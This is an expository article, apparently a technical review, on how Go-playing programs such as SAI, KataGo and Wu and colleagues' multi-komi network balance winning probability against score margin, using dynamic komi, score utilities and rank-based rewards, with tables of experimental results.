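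A target win rate of 80% to 85% keeps a winning program closer to the real komi than a target just below 50%. Baudiš and Gailly call the new version great in handicap games but "point-hungry in endgame". This is one of the few direct signs that dynamic komi changes how a program plays when ahead, because Baudiš judged his rules by games won, not margins.

### One network for 41 values of komi

Dynamic komi is easy to use with random simulations because each one ends with a score, and the program only has to subtract a different komi to find the winner. AlphaGo's value network gives a winrate only for a komi of 7.5, so changing the komi in the rollouts would affect only half of the program's evaluation.

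Wu and colleagues solved this with a multi-labelled value network, which has 41 outputs that give the winrate at each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. To train it, they played 30 million self-play games until every point on the board had an owner, then worked out who would have won at each komi. If Black finished three points ahead on the board, the game counts as a Black win for every komi up to 2.5 and as a loss from 3.5 upwards.

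The position discussed earlier, in which Black's winrate fell from 60% at a komi of 2.5 to 34% at 7.5, comes from a game that ended this way. Its winrates come in pairs:

| Komi | Black's winrate | Label from the finished game |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 2.5 | 60% | Win |
| 3.5 and 4.5 | 51% | Loss |
| 5.5 and 6.5 | 42% | Loss |
| 7.5 and 8.5 | 34% | Loss |

The pairs arise because the board has an odd number of points. If the players divide all 361 between them, their scores differ by an odd number, which can't fall between 1.5 and 2.5 or between 3.5 and 4.5. Only 1.5% of the self-play games ended with an even difference.

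The winrate crosses 50% between 4.5 and 5.5, so the network predicts that Black will finish five points ahead, two more than in the actual game. In games played by strong amateurs, such predictions were within three points of the real score about 20% of the time at the start and 75% near the end. Some of the errors come from the players, who may have given up points to secure a win.

Each label records only a win or a loss, but together the 41 labels give the score, at least within their range. This extra information made the program stronger even at the normal komi. The program with 41 outputs won 60.4% of 500 games against the same program with a single output, at one second per move. A version that also predicted who would own each point won 67.6%.

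### Handicap games with and without dynamic komi

Because Wu and colleagues' program has a winrate for every komi, it no longer has to adjust the komi one point at a time. Under the new rule, it finds the nearest komi at which the winrate is between 45% and 55%, then moves a fraction r of the way there from the real komi. If Black's winrate is 57% at a komi of 10.5 and 53% at 11.5, the target is 11.5. If the real komi is 7.5, the program uses 11.5 when r is 1 and 9.5 when r is 0.5.

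In full-board tests of the rules, the program played White and gave an older version of itself a handicap of one to four stones. A one-stone handicap means Black moves first and White receives only half a point of komi. Each figure comes from 250 games at one second per move.

| Rule for komi | 1 stone | 2 stones | 3 stones | 4 stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dynamic komi | 74.0% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 10.8% |
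| Value-based | 71.6% | 46.8% | 30.4% | 9.2% |
| Score-based, from rollouts | 76.0% | 58.0% | 38.0% | 22.0% |
| New rule, from 41 winrates | 80.0% | 57.2% | 41.6% | 18.4% |

With one or two handicap stones, the new rule's advantage over no dynamic komi could be chance. Over all 1,000 games, the new rule won 49.3%, compared with 41.3% without dynamic komi, a difference of about four standard errors. The older score-based rule won 48.5%, so the elaborate search for the right komi seems to matter less than using dynamic komi at all. In even games, the new rule won 83.2%, compared with 80.8% without dynamic komi, which could also be chance.

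The value-based rule, which Baudiš had found best, did not help here. Wu and colleagues explain that each point of komi changes a value network's estimate much more than it changes rollout results, so a komi adjusted one point at a time lags behind the combined winrate. Slow adjustment had been good enough when programs used only random simulations.

Dynamic komi also seems to need a network that can adjust to the changed komi. When Wu and colleagues used a network with a single output, so that only the rollouts responded to the change, their program won 42.8% of its handicap games with the score-based rule and 41.9% with the new rule. But the single-output network was weaker to begin with, which probably explains part of the drop.

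These results show that a program can win more games by moving the line between a win and a loss when it is behind. They don't show how many slack moves this prevents when the program is ahead, because the tests counted wins and the program usually started at a disadvantage.

Slack moves may also distort the labels. The self-play games used a komi of 7.5, and the policy network that played them had learned only to win. Suppose White is 10.5 points ahead, gives away 10 and wins by half a point. Black then finishes seven points ahead on the board, so the training data record a White loss at a komi of 0.5. But had the game been played with that komi, White would have been only 3.5 points ahead before the slack moves and would have had a reason to keep the lead. Morandin and colleagues similarly object in a footnote that counting one finished game under several komi values relies on players who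 try to keep every point.

### SAI's winrate curve

SAI instead plays separate games with different komi values, and each game counts only as a win or a loss at its own komi. Playing enough games for every possible komi would be far too expensive, so Morandin and colleagues assume that the winrate follows an S-shaped curve with two parameters. If the player to move receives x bonus points, the chance of winning is

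ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

Here α is the player's expected lead on the board, and k is the komi from that player's side, which is +7.5 for White and −7.5 for Black. The expected margin is α + k. The program sets x to −n to find the chance of winning by more than n points.

Each point multiplies the odds of winning by e^β, where β is the slope. The slope was 0.2 in the earlier table, where a point multiplied the odds by 1.22, and 4 in the endgame example, where a point multiplied them by 55.

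SAI's network replaces the single winrate with two numbers, α (the lead in points) and β (the slope of the winrate curve), so one evaluation gives the winrate for every komi. But one game result can't determine both numbers. A winrate of 88% at the real komi could mean a lead of 10 points with a slope of 0.2 or a lead of 2 points with a slope of 1. With a five-point penalty, the winrate falls to 73% in the first case and 5% in the second.

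The network must therefore be trained on similar positions with different komi values. Games from the empty board begin with a komi drawn from a range that is plausible by the current network's estimates, because an extreme komi would put one side hopelessly behind before the first move and lead to strange games. To get extreme values in natural positions, SAI also branches games, giving each position a 2% chance of becoming the start of a new game, with the komi set to make that game even.

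For example, if Black is 30 points ahead on the board, the branched game gives White a komi of about 30. Either copy of the program can now win, so every point matters, whereas with the normal komi the game would already be decided. The reward is still a plain win or loss, and the network learns to judge lopsided boards from games whose result is in doubt. About one training game in three was a branch.

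Training then adjusts α and β together so that the winrate they give at the game's komi matches the results. Near the end of games on a 7×7 board, SAI's estimate of the lead was typically within half a point of the true lead. Morandin and colleagues could not get this result without branching.

### How λ and μ change the target

Although SAI estimates the whole curve of winrate at each komi, it still gives away points, as Leela Zero does, if its search uses the winrate at the real komi. Two settings, λ and μ, make the search use another part of the curve.

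Each setting is a number from 0 to 1, and μ can't exceed λ. To turn λ into a number of points, SAI takes a weighted average of its current winrate and 50%:

target winrate = λ · 50% + (1 − λ) · current winrate

It then finds the bonus or penalty that would give the current position this winrate, and does the same for μ. The search values each later position by its average winrate over the range between these two bonuses or penalties. When λ and μ are both 0, this is the ordinary winrate at the real komi, and when both are 1, SAI always plays as if the current position were even.

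In the forum thread *New networks Leela Zero, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence*, frmor, SAI's main author, gives an example with λ = 0.3 and μ = 0. SAI is Black with a winrate of 80%, so the target is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 80% = 71%. A komi of about 9.3 would lower Black's winrate to 71%, so SAI compares moves by their average winrate over komi values from 7.5 to 9.3.

The effect is much larger when the program is far ahead. For example, SAI might have an expected lead of 9 points with a slope of 1, one move that would raise the expected lead to 12 points, and another that would lower it to 6, both without changing the slope.

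| Setting | Penalty in points | Value with a lead of 12 | Value with a lead of 6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 0 | 0.99999 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| λ = 0.5, μ = 0 | 0 to 7.9 | 0.998 | 0.742 | 0.256 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 0 to 9 | 0.995 | 0.662 | 0.333 |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 9 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.905 |

At the real komi, the moves' winrates differ by only 0.0025, which a small error in the network could easily reverse. After a 9-point penalty, leads of 12 and 6 become +3 and −3, and the difference grows to 0.905. Averaging over penalties from 0 to 9 points is a compromise, because the real komi still counts. The table also shows that λ = 0.5 gives more than half the full penalty. The weighted average applies to the winrate, and the curve is so steep that lowering the winrate to 75% takes a penalty of 7.9 points.

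SAI chooses the range once, at the position where it has to move, and uses it throughout the search. If it chose a new range for each later position, then after a mistake that turned a 9-point lead into a 3-point deficit, it would give itself bonus points and rate the position as almost even. With the range fixed in advance, SAI penalises the mistake more heavily than it would at the real komi.

These settings mainly affect how a finished network plays. Morandin and colleagues found that high values of λ and μ during training made SAI weaker, so they mostly kept μ at 0 and λ at 0 or 0.1. SAI therefore learns mostly by playing to win, and can then aim for a larger margin without further training.

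### What the extra points cost

Morandin and colleagues tested the settings on 9×9 with three strong SAI networks, against copies of themselves and against three weaker networks. The table shows the strong networks' results as White, with a komi of 7.5 and 1,000 visits per move. The last row is for a version that played for points only when its winrate was above 50%, and otherwise played to win.

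| Setting | Wins against the weakest network | Average winning margin | Wins against itself | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 97.2% | 7.5 | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| λ = 0.5, μ = 0 | 96.8% | 12.3 | 61.8% | 11.4 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 96.5% | 16.6 | 57.3% | 13.6 |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 80.8% | 31.2 | 43.8% | 15.5 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0, above 50% only | 95.5% | 23.5 | 60.8% | 18.8 |

Against the weakest network, the greediest setting added 23.7 points to the average win but cut the share of games won from 97.2% to 80.8%. When the program sought extra points only if its estimated chance of winning was above 50%, the average win grew by 16.0 points and it still won 95.5% of games. Morandin and colleagues put this gain at 16.8 points in the published version of the study.

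The margins cover only the games SAI won, which makes the greediest setting look better than it was. If every loss had been by 30 points, the more cautious version with the threshold would have had the higher average margin over all games, at 21.1 points compared with 19.4 for the greediest setting.

Playing for extra points reduces SAI's share of wins more when its opponent is equally strong. Against itself, SAI with a 50% threshold won by about ten points more than without it, but its share of wins fell from 69.2% to 60.8%. The game may still be open when the winrate is above 50%, so SAI does make its win safer by giving up some of the points it normally gives up. With a 70% threshold, SAI won 64.3% of its games and its margin grew by 6.4 points. A threshold near 100% would limit the change to decided positions, where slack moves occur, but Morandin and colleagues tested only 50% and 70%.

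Aiming for a larger margin reduced the program's wins more when it played Black. As Black, the greediest setting (λ = μ = 1) won only 60.2% of its games against the weakest network, compared with 97.2% at λ = μ = 0. Against itself, it won 0.5%. SAI estimates that Black starts half a point behind. At the greediest setting, the program gives itself a bonus that offsets this deficit, so it rates a half-point loss as no worse than an even game.

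The threshold removes this bonus because it restores the real komi whenever SAI is behind. It raised Black's share of wins against the weakest network from 70.2% to 91.3% at λ = 1 and μ = 0.5. The threshold also produced larger wins, though the reason is less obvious. For example, White's average margin at λ = 1 and μ = 0 rose from 16.6 to 23.5 points.

frmor recommends setting both λ and μ to 0 against a strong opponent, and SAI used those values in its matches against humans. The published study adds a warning from a much stronger opponent: Leela Zero won 359 of 400 games against SAI set to seek points. That result reflects the difference in strength between the programs as well as the change of aim.

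### Starting far behind

A variable komi also lets SAI play handicap games with an uncertain outcome from the start. Playing White against the weakest network, the strong networks won 79% of their games with a komi of 1.5 and 15% with a komi of −0.5. A komi of 0.5 made the games roughly even. So on a small board, one or two points can decide which player is favoured, even when the players differ greatly in strength.

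A handicap of two stones was much harder to overcome. With a komi of 0.5, the strong networks won only one game between them, and the games became even only at a komi of about 10.5. Morandin and colleagues then looked at cases in between, where White was well behind but not quite lost, to see whether a virtual bonus would keep SAI playing solidly until the weaker network made a mistake.

With two stones against them and six points added to White's komi, two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of their games at λ = 0. At λ = 0.5, those two won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third network won more often at λ = 0 and did not improve at λ = 0.5. Raising λ to 1 brought no further gain for any of them, and the results were inconsistent when the handicap was smaller.

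A bonus can make moves easier to compare, but it gives SAI no information about which mistakes the opponent is likely to make. If the program still counts the bonus points after the opponent has blundered and the game is close, it may choose a position that loses at the real komi. Morandin and colleagues suggest switching back to the real komi at that moment, but did not test this.

AlphaGo won its four-stone handicap games against much weaker programs without dynamic komi, so handicap play does not require it. Dynamic komi seems most useful when the stronger player's advantage roughly equals the handicap, because a better choice among difficult moves can then still change the result.

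### From 9×9 to the full board

SAI's developers began a 19×19 training run in 2019, using computing power from volunteers. According to SAI's wiki, a cycle started with 2,560 complete games with different komi values, followed by branched games until the total reached 5,120. While the branched games were being played, the developers trained ten candidate networks and chose the one that did best in short matches against the current network.

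On the project's page, Morandin and colleagues warned that SAI would be "quite weak for many months" on the full board. SAI did play weakly in a forum member's early tests, where one network lost 16 of 20 games to the program Zen set to 2 dan, a strong amateur level. In early 2020 the project moved to a larger network with 12 layers of 256 filters, the size used in the second 9×9 run.

No published study seems to have repeated the measurements of λ and μ on 19×19, and the available evidence is closer to anecdote. In a later part of *New networks Leela Zero, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence*, georgenan tried SAI on a full-board endgame problem that White wins by one point with correct play and no komi. SAI chose the same first move as other strong programs when μ was below 0.2, but a different one when μ was 0.5. georgenan found SAI more accurate than KataGo on this problem, but SAI misjudged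 a group of ten stones, and the test used a μ above λ, which is outside the intended range.

Playing for extra points could reduce the chance of winning by quite a different amount on the full board, where a program has more time to recover from a risky move but also more places to lose a lead while chasing points. Baudiš tested dynamic komi on 19×19, as did Wu and colleagues, but they counted wins and not margins.

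Many players turned to KataGo for handicap games on the full board. Instead of adjusting the komi, KataGo tries to maximise points as well as its chance of winning. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* attributes KataGo's popularity partly to its strong moves when it starts far behind.

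## How can points be added to the goal without outweighing the win?

KataGo still counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1, but it adds a smaller reward for points, which makes some wins slightly better than others. Wu capped this reward so that no number of points can make a loss better than a win. He added it to make the program more useful for reviewing human games and for playing with a handicap. Leela Zero Score had dropped the win from its goal altogether, and SAI changes what counts as a win.

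### The score utility

If x is the final margin, KataGo's search tries to maximise the expected value of

sign(x) + 0.5 · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is the usual +1 or −1. The second is the score utility, where x₀ is the margin the network predicts just before the search begins and b is the width of the board, 19 on a full board. The arctangent is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at zero and levels off at −π/2 and π/2. Multiplying it by 2/π and then by 0.5 keeps the score utility between −0.5 and +0.5. Wu lowered the 0.5 to 0.4 after the first two days of KataGo's main training run.

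Suppose the network predicts that Black will win by 10 points on a full board, and Black finds a way to win by 12. The score utility rises from 0 to 0.5 · (2/π) · arctan(2/19), or about 0.033. Each percentage point of winrate is worth 0.02, so the two extra points count as much as 1.7 percentage points of winrate. Larger gains earn more, but at a falling rate:

| Points above the predicted margin | Score utility | Equivalent gain in winrate (percentage points) |
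|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.033 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 0.258 | 12.9 |
| 40 | 0.359 | 17.9 |
| 100 | 0.440 | 22.0 |

The curve flattens so that the program pursues simple, likely gains rather than long shots. A program that maximised its average score would value a certain gain of 5 points and a 5% chance of 100 points equally. In KataGo's score utility, the certain gain is worth 0.082 and the long shot only 0.022. The curve also flattens for losses, so a small chance of losing a huge number of points does not lead the program to reject a good move.

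The final margin is uncertain during the game, so the network predicts its mean and standard deviation. KataGo then averages the score utility over a normal distribution with those two values, using a precomputed table. This makes points count for less when the margin is more uncertain. Raising the mean by two points adds about 0.031 to the average utility if the standard deviation is 5 points, but only about 0.022 if it is 19, because more of the possible results lie on the flat parts of the utility curve.

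### How much winrate will KataGo give up?

Any win is worth more than 0.5 in total and any loss less than −0.5, so KataGo always prefers a guaranteed win to a guaranteed loss. But while the game is undecided, most choices are between different chances of winning, and KataGo will accept some extra risk of losing to gain points.

In the earlier example, move A won by 1.5 points with probability 0.95, move B won by 21.5 points with probability 0.75, and both lost by 10.5 points otherwise. If x₀ is set to the average margin after A, which is 0.9, the total value of A is 0.90 and that of B is 0.65, so KataGo plays A. It would switch to B if B won more than about 85% of the time. A program that maximises only its chance of winning would switch if B won more than 95% of the time, and one that maximises the margin would switch at about 36%.

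KataGo therefore still gives up many points for a safer win, but it rejects some trades that a plain win-lose program would make. In this example, it would give up nearly ten percentage points of winrate for 20 extra points. The ceiling limits how much winrate it will give up, but the amount can still be significant. With a weight of 0.5, even an unlimited gain above the predicted margin could never be worth more than 25 percentage points of winrate.

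### Why the curve moves with the lead

A fixed curve centred on zero would do little to discourage slack moves, because most of them occur when the lead is already large. A 60-point lead is far out on the flat part of the curve, where two more points would add only 0.003. Centring the curve on the predicted margin puts the steep part around the margins that the program's possible moves would lead to, so two points are again worth 0.033.

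The problem is worst in handicap games. *Table* (antti, 2020) reports that KataGo rates a game with nine handicap stones as even only if White receives about 122.5 points of komi. Without that komi, and with the curve centred on zero, saving two points would gain White less than 0.001.

The centre is only an estimate. antti had first used KataGo's direct forecast for nine stones, 110.7 points, but with a komi of 110 the program still evaluated White as behind. A 12-point error in the forecast matters little to the score utility, because a point that far from the centre still keeps about 70% of its full value.

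KataGo sets the centre once before each search and keeps it fixed until it has chosen a move. If it reset the centre for every position in the search, each position would be at the middle of its own curve and get a score utility of about zero, however many points the program had gained or lost on the way. SAI fixes its range of komi values at the start of the search for a similar reason.

### Three winning moves again

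The effect is easiest to see in the position where moves C, D and E all won, with winrates so close that errors in the estimates decided between them. If the predicted margin is 11.5 points, KataGo's goal gives these values:

| Move | Margin | Value of winrate | Score utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | +21.5 | 0.988 | +0.154 | 1.142 |
| D | +11.5 | 0.986 | 0 | 0.986 |
| E | +1.5 | 0.984 | −0.154 | 0.830 |

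An error of 0.6 percentage points in a winrate changes a total by 0.012, which is much too small to reorder the moves. With the score utility, the search also overcomes the policy network's preference for E and gives C about 91% of the visits, up from 22% in the plain win-lose search. The policy network learns from these visits, so its preference for E should fade over the next rounds of training.

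A later change to KataGo's search helps it handle small differences in value. According to KataGo's page of methods, since June 2021 the program has scaled the exploration constant by how much the evaluations in the search vary. If every difference in value doubles, the constant has to double too for the search to behave as before. In a calm position where all values are close, the constant shrinks, and the search concentrates its visits on the slightly better moves instead of spreading them over moves that are consistently a little worse. Leela Zero Score seems to have lacked this adjustment when it divided every score by 81.

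### Predicting the score is a separate change

Rewarding the program for points is different from training its network to predict points, and KataGo does both. The predictions are extra outputs of the network, and the score utility uses one of them. A program could learn to make all these predictions and still play only to win.

One of KataGo's outputs forecasts who will own each point on the board when the game ends, and another gives a probability for every possible final margin. Training compares the margin forecast with the real result in two ways. Suppose Black won by 3.5 points. One error term depends only on the probability the network gave to exactly 3.5. The other compares cumulative probabilities, so it also depends on how far the forecast was from the real margin. If the network put all its probability on 5.5, this error would be 2, and if it put it all on 25.5, the error would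 be 22. KataGo still has a separate forecast of the winner, trained only on wins and losses.

To measure what these predictions contribute, Wu ran a shorter training run without the ownership and score targets and compared it with the main run after the same amount of self-play computation, about two days' worth. The main run was rated 1,329 Elo and the run without the targets 1,139. With that 190-point gap, the main run's network would win about three games in four. The run without the targets needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu tested five other components in the same way, and removing any one of them made no bigger difference.

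Wu's explanation is that the value network gets only one noisy win or loss to learn from per game, while the policy network gets a whole distribution of visits at every move. If the value network predicts that a group of stones is safe and the opponent captures it, the result shows only that the game was lost. The network then needs many other games to learn which part of the board caused the loss. The ownership target shows directly that those stones died. Wu presents this as an intuition and says he has no formal evidence for it, but the same reasoning would explain why predicting ownership had already strengthened the program with 41 komi outputs.

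The 190 points may not be due to prediction alone. KataGo can't calculate the score utility without a score forecast, so the run probably lost its reward for points as well. The final paper describes the run only as lacking the targets, but an early version, dated February 2019, says that a similar run had also lost the score utility, "since the neural net can no longer predict score".

That early version also reports a run that kept the predictions but removed the score utility. This run learned more slowly too, although Wu shows the difference only in a graph and gives no rating. In its training games, the search spread its visits more evenly over the possible moves. This fits one of his original reasons for rewarding points, which was to keep the policy's training targets sharp and informative. Without a reward for points, the distribution of visits in decided positions is mostly the same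 as the policy.

So the score utility probably accounts for part of the 190 points. Its share is unclear because the two sets of runs used different versions of the program, and the test without the utility went only as far as strong amateur level. Still, the result suggests that rewarding a program for points can help it learn to win, at least early in training.

### Why KataGo finishes its training games

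KataGo needs games played to the end to train these extra outputs. When a player resigns, the winner is known, but the final owner of each point and the margin are not.

Leaving out the resigned games would not solve the problem, because those are the games with large leads. The network would learn about scores mainly from games that stayed close until the end, and would probably underestimate the margin in lopsided positions. KataGo avoids this by playing out lost games with searches that use less computation, which the methods page calls "soft resignation".

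Score forecasts also help keep some training games from being lopsided. In 5% of training games, Black gets free extra moves at the start, and in nine out of ten of these, KataGo uses its forecast to give White a compensating komi. The network therefore trains on positions with a large handicap that either side can still win.

The promotion test still counts only wins. A new network must win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one, with komi fixed at 7.5, so a network that scored more points but won fewer games than that would fail.

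### Later settings

The goal in KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, has two score terms instead of one. A win or loss still has a weight of 1.0. The "dynamic" score term, whose centre follows the predicted margin, has a default weight of 0.30, and the "static" one has a weight of 0.10. Together they can add or subtract at most 0.40, the same limit as in the later part of the original training run.

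The dynamic curve is also narrower, with a scale of 0.75. If this scale multiplies the width of the board, two points near the centre of the curve are worth about 0.027 on a full board, almost the same as with the original curve and a weight of 0.4. The static term adds a little more in close games.

KataGo now moves the centre of the dynamic curve 20% of the way from the predicted margin towards zero, up to a cap. With a predicted lead of 30 points, the centre is at 24, so the predicted lead is slightly past the steepest part of the curve. Gaining ten points then raises the dynamic term by less than losing ten would lower it. The term is about 0.022 higher for a guaranteed lead of 30 than for an even chance of 20 or 40, a difference equivalent to a little over one percentage point of winrate. With the centre at 30, the two would tie. For a player who is behind, the same shift favours the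 gamble. The points term therefore weakly encourages caution when ahead and risk when behind, as the win-lose reward does.

According to the file, KataGo also infers from the handicap whether it is stronger or weaker than its opponent and adjusts its forecasts accordingly, which greatly improves its handicap play. The score utility can't do this because it carries no information about the opponent.

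Some of the other defaults affect play in decided positions. One gives KataGo a small incentive to play more like a human at the end of the game, for example by not wasting time on moves in its own territory. Another cuts the search to 40% of its normal size when KataGo is winning by a wide margin, so that people don't have to wait. According to the file, this setting should be switched off for controlled matches. With the default file, a test for slack moves would use a weaker search in the positions where slack moves are most likely.

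### Does KataGo still give points away?

In 2019 or soon after, players on a Go forum noticed that KataGo's score forecasts didn't behave like ordinary points. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a thread with spook, Spight and others, Wu gave the example of Black passing on the first move. KataGo's estimate of a fair komi was about 7 points, so passing should lower Black's expected score by twice that, or 14 points, because it makes Black the second player without any komi. KataGo's forecast fell by 20 points instead.

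Wu's explanation was that the network predicted the player who had passed would lose another six points, on average, later in the game. The player would lose them by trying complicated moves that offer some chance of catching up but lose more if they fail. So KataGo's training games still included this kind of trade despite the score utility, and the network had learned to predict it.

He also described a player choosing between a quiet move that certainly loses by about 4 points and a complicated one that loses by 20 on average but sometimes wins. A program with a plain win-lose reward would choose the complicated move if it had any chance of winning. Under the original score utility, with the centre at −20 and the results of the complicated move spread evenly around it, the 16 points saved by the quiet move add about 0.22 to its utility. The program would then choose the complicated move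 only if it won more than about 11% of the time.

In response to the thread, Wu added a second forecast, the number of points the komi would have to change by to make the position even. In the example this is 4 points, not 20. He thought it would be more useful to people reviewing their games, because a mistake that loses four points would show up as a four-point drop. He expected the new target to reduce self-play efficiency by several percent. Posting as lightvector, he later said he would keep the old forecast for the score utility, because he was nervous that swapping it would break the mathematics of adding the two terms. Both terms are averages over the games the program expects to play, while the second forecast describes a game with a different komi.

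None of this shows how often KataGo gives up points for nothing. The three-move example suggests that such slack moves should become much rarer, and *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* says that KataGo's curve "works well in practice". But there seems to be no published comparison of the same network with the score utility on and off. This would be easy to test, since a user can set both weights to zero without retraining. Husna and Müller's endgame puzzles would be a good place to start because they have exact scores, although a complete test would also have to count wins in full games.

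The evidence on strength is better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the score utility either. In three 400-game matches under different conditions, KataGo won 239, 246 and 254 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, which plays only to win. KataGo differed from ELF in many other ways, and most of its advantage probably came from those. The matches do at least show that a points term of this size is compatible with very strong play.

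### Rewarding rank instead of points

Wu had to choose several numbers for KataGo's curve, including its weight and width. In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, Schmidt and colleagues call the curve ad hoc and propose a reward that needs only a ranking of results from worst to best. A player's reward at the end of a game is the share of recent games in which a player on the same side did worse.

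Suppose Black's margins in ten recent games were −20.5, −8.5, −4.5, −2.5, −0.5, +1.5, +3.5, +5.5, +11.5 and +41.5. A win by 7.5 points beats eight of the ten results and earns 0.8. A win by 21.5 earns 0.9, and a win by 61.5 earns 1. As with KataGo's curve, extra points are worth most where results are common, but here the shape comes from the recent games, so it adapts as the program improves and its results draw closer together.

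The reward for a given result changes during training, so the network can't learn to forecast the reward directly. Instead, it forecasts the result, and the program converts this into a reward using the latest ranking. If the network gives one result a 60% chance and another 40%, the position's value is 60% of the first result's current reward plus 40% of the second's. KataGo separates forecast and reward in much the same way, because the centre of its score reward moves before every search.

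However, points can still outweigh the win when the reward is based only on a ranking. In the list of ten games, the narrowest win is one step above the narrowest loss, just as a win by 5.5 is one step above a win by 3.5. Suppose Black's recent margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15 points. A win by 1.5 then beats 54% of them, a win by 21.5 beats 92% and a loss by 10.5 beats 24%. Move A has an expected reward of 0.52 and move B 0.75, so the program would play B and lose one game in four.

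Schmidt and colleagues add an optional bonus for winning. They treat each reward as the average result of many imaginary two-game matches, in which the players swap sides and the player with the better combined result wins. A player who wins both games gets a full point. If each player wins one game, the one with the better margin gets only α, a number below 1. This leaves a gap between the rewards for the worst win and the best loss. On a scale from −1 to +1, with α at 0.5 and equal numbers of wins and losses, rewards range from about −0.75 to −0.25 for losses and from about 0.25 to 0.75 for wins.

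Even that isn't enough in the example, where move A gets 0.25 and move B gets 0.38. A scores higher only if α is below about 0.3. A program that should put winning first would therefore need a carefully chosen α, the kind of setting the ranking was meant to avoid. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus adds a parameter.

### A race between two kings

They tested the idea in a small game with two chess kings on a board 3 squares wide and 9 long. Each king starts on its own back row and moves one square in any direction. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the opposite back row, and a game that lasts 180 moves, counting both sides, is a draw. The game has no points, so they ranked quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones.

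A computer can play this game perfectly, so the researchers tested each program against a perfect player. After every 25 training games, the program played 18 games against it, two from each of the nine possible starting positions. The program's penalty depended on the results and on how quickly the games ended, and was zero for perfect play.

| Reward in training | Result against the perfect player |
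|---|---|
| Win, draw or loss only | Slow to improve, and still not perfect at the end |
| Hand-tuned bonus for speed | Reached perfect play quickly |
| Ranking | Slow start, then quickly reached strong play |
| Ranking with a bonus for winning (α = 0.5) | Faster at first, then stuck for a while |

The programs with the plain reward had a version of the slack-move problem. They made moves that kept a theoretical win but delayed it, and some of these games reached the move limit and ended in draws. Even after the programs had mostly stopped doing this, they didn't hold out as long as possible in lost positions, because a slow loss brought no more reward than a quick one.

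The hand-tuned reward had an advantage because the researchers used the same formula to calculate the penalty. The ranking came close to the hand-tuned reward's performance without using the formula. It starts slowly because there is nothing to rank until some games have finished, so the program plays at random at first. Schmidt and colleagues suggest starting with an ordinary reward and switching later, which would be possible because the network predicts results, not rewards.

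They name Go as a natural next step but did not test it. Their game also leaves out the hardest part of the problem in Go. The quickest forced win is certain even against a perfect player, so a program that plays well enough never has to choose between speed and safety. A Go program that can't read to the end of the game has to choose between points and safety throughout the middle game, and there the ranking could favour move B.

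## Is giving up points a fault in the reward?

A program that gives up 20 points and still wins earns the full win-lose reward, so by that standard it has made no mistake. Whether the reward itself is at fault depends on what people want the program to do. Researchers who disagree about slack moves often have different goals in mind:

| Goal | Does a win-lose reward express it? |
|---|---|
| Winning even games | Yes |
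| Helping people study | Only partly, because it ignores what a move costs in points |
| Playing handicap games | Yes, but the training has to include suitable games |
| Perfect play | Yes, if perfect means never giving up a win; no, if it means the best possible score |

### Winning even games

The rules of Go support the win-lose reward, because a win by half a point is still a win. Silver and colleagues call winning games "the correct goal", but they are contrasting it with predicting human moves, not with winning by more points. The choice between moves A and B is a better argument, because a program that maximised points would play B and lose 20 more games in every 100.

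During AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defended its strange moves on similar grounds. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) argues that people who disagree with AlphaGo's choice of move should conclude that they have misjudged the chances of winning. Human players build a visible lead because it usually helps them win, but a stronger player may not need one. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added that the defeat partly invalidated his argument. He now thought most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. A slack move can be neither clever nor stupid, since it may have no hidden purpose and still not harm the result.

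Schmidt and colleagues object more directly in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*. They say that slack moves occasionally lose enough of an advantage to change the result, and that learning only the category of result can therefore impede generalisation. They give no games, figures or source for this.

The experiment with two chess kings provides some support, since some programs delayed a win until the 180-move limit turned it into a draw. But the plain reward also gave less for a draw than for a win, so it discouraged these delays, and the programs mostly stopped making them. Their remaining weakness, losing too quickly, did not reduce the number of games they won.

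The published curves also make it hard to tell how many wins the program lost through the delays. Schmidt and colleagues scored a win as 1, less 1/180 for each move either side had played, and a draw as 0. In one of their sample positions, the best move wins in 11 moves and another wins in 15. Choosing the slower win lowers the score by 4/180, or about 0.02. Drawing a game that the program could have won in 20 moves lowers it by 0.89, as much as 40 of these slower wins. The curves combine both kinds of loss in one total.

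Even if slack moves lose some won games, winning can still be the right goal, because the reward already counts those games as losses. The argument about generalisation is more promising. A reward has to define the goal and give the program enough information to learn how to reach it. KataGo seems to have learned faster when it also predicted scores and earned a small reward for points. Points may therefore be useful in training even if the only goal is to win.

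### Helping people study

Morandin and colleagues want programs to maximise the score partly so that people can learn the best way to finish a game, and the best sequence of moves in any position. A program that plays only to win can teach this poorly. It may play move E and win by 1.5 points when move C would have won by 21.5. A student who copies that local sequence in a close game gives up 20 points and loses. The winrates don't help much, because 99.4% and 99.2% look almost the same.

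On the other hand, a program that maximised the expected margin would recommend B, even though a student who wants to win should learn to play A. For most students, the most useful program would show both the chance of winning and how many points each move gives up.

For study, the reward does leave out something people want, and adding a score display to a win-lose program only partly makes up for it. A network can forecast the score without any reward for points, but the forecast allows for the points that players in the training games usually lose later, as KataGo's did. A student would then see the wrong value for the position and might not notice a mistake that lost several points.

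### Playing handicap games

Morandin and colleagues also connect playing for points with handicap games. They suggest ranking players by the points handicap at which they win half their games, and helping students improve by gradually reducing their handicap. But both uses need only win-loss results, as long as the program can play at different values of komi.

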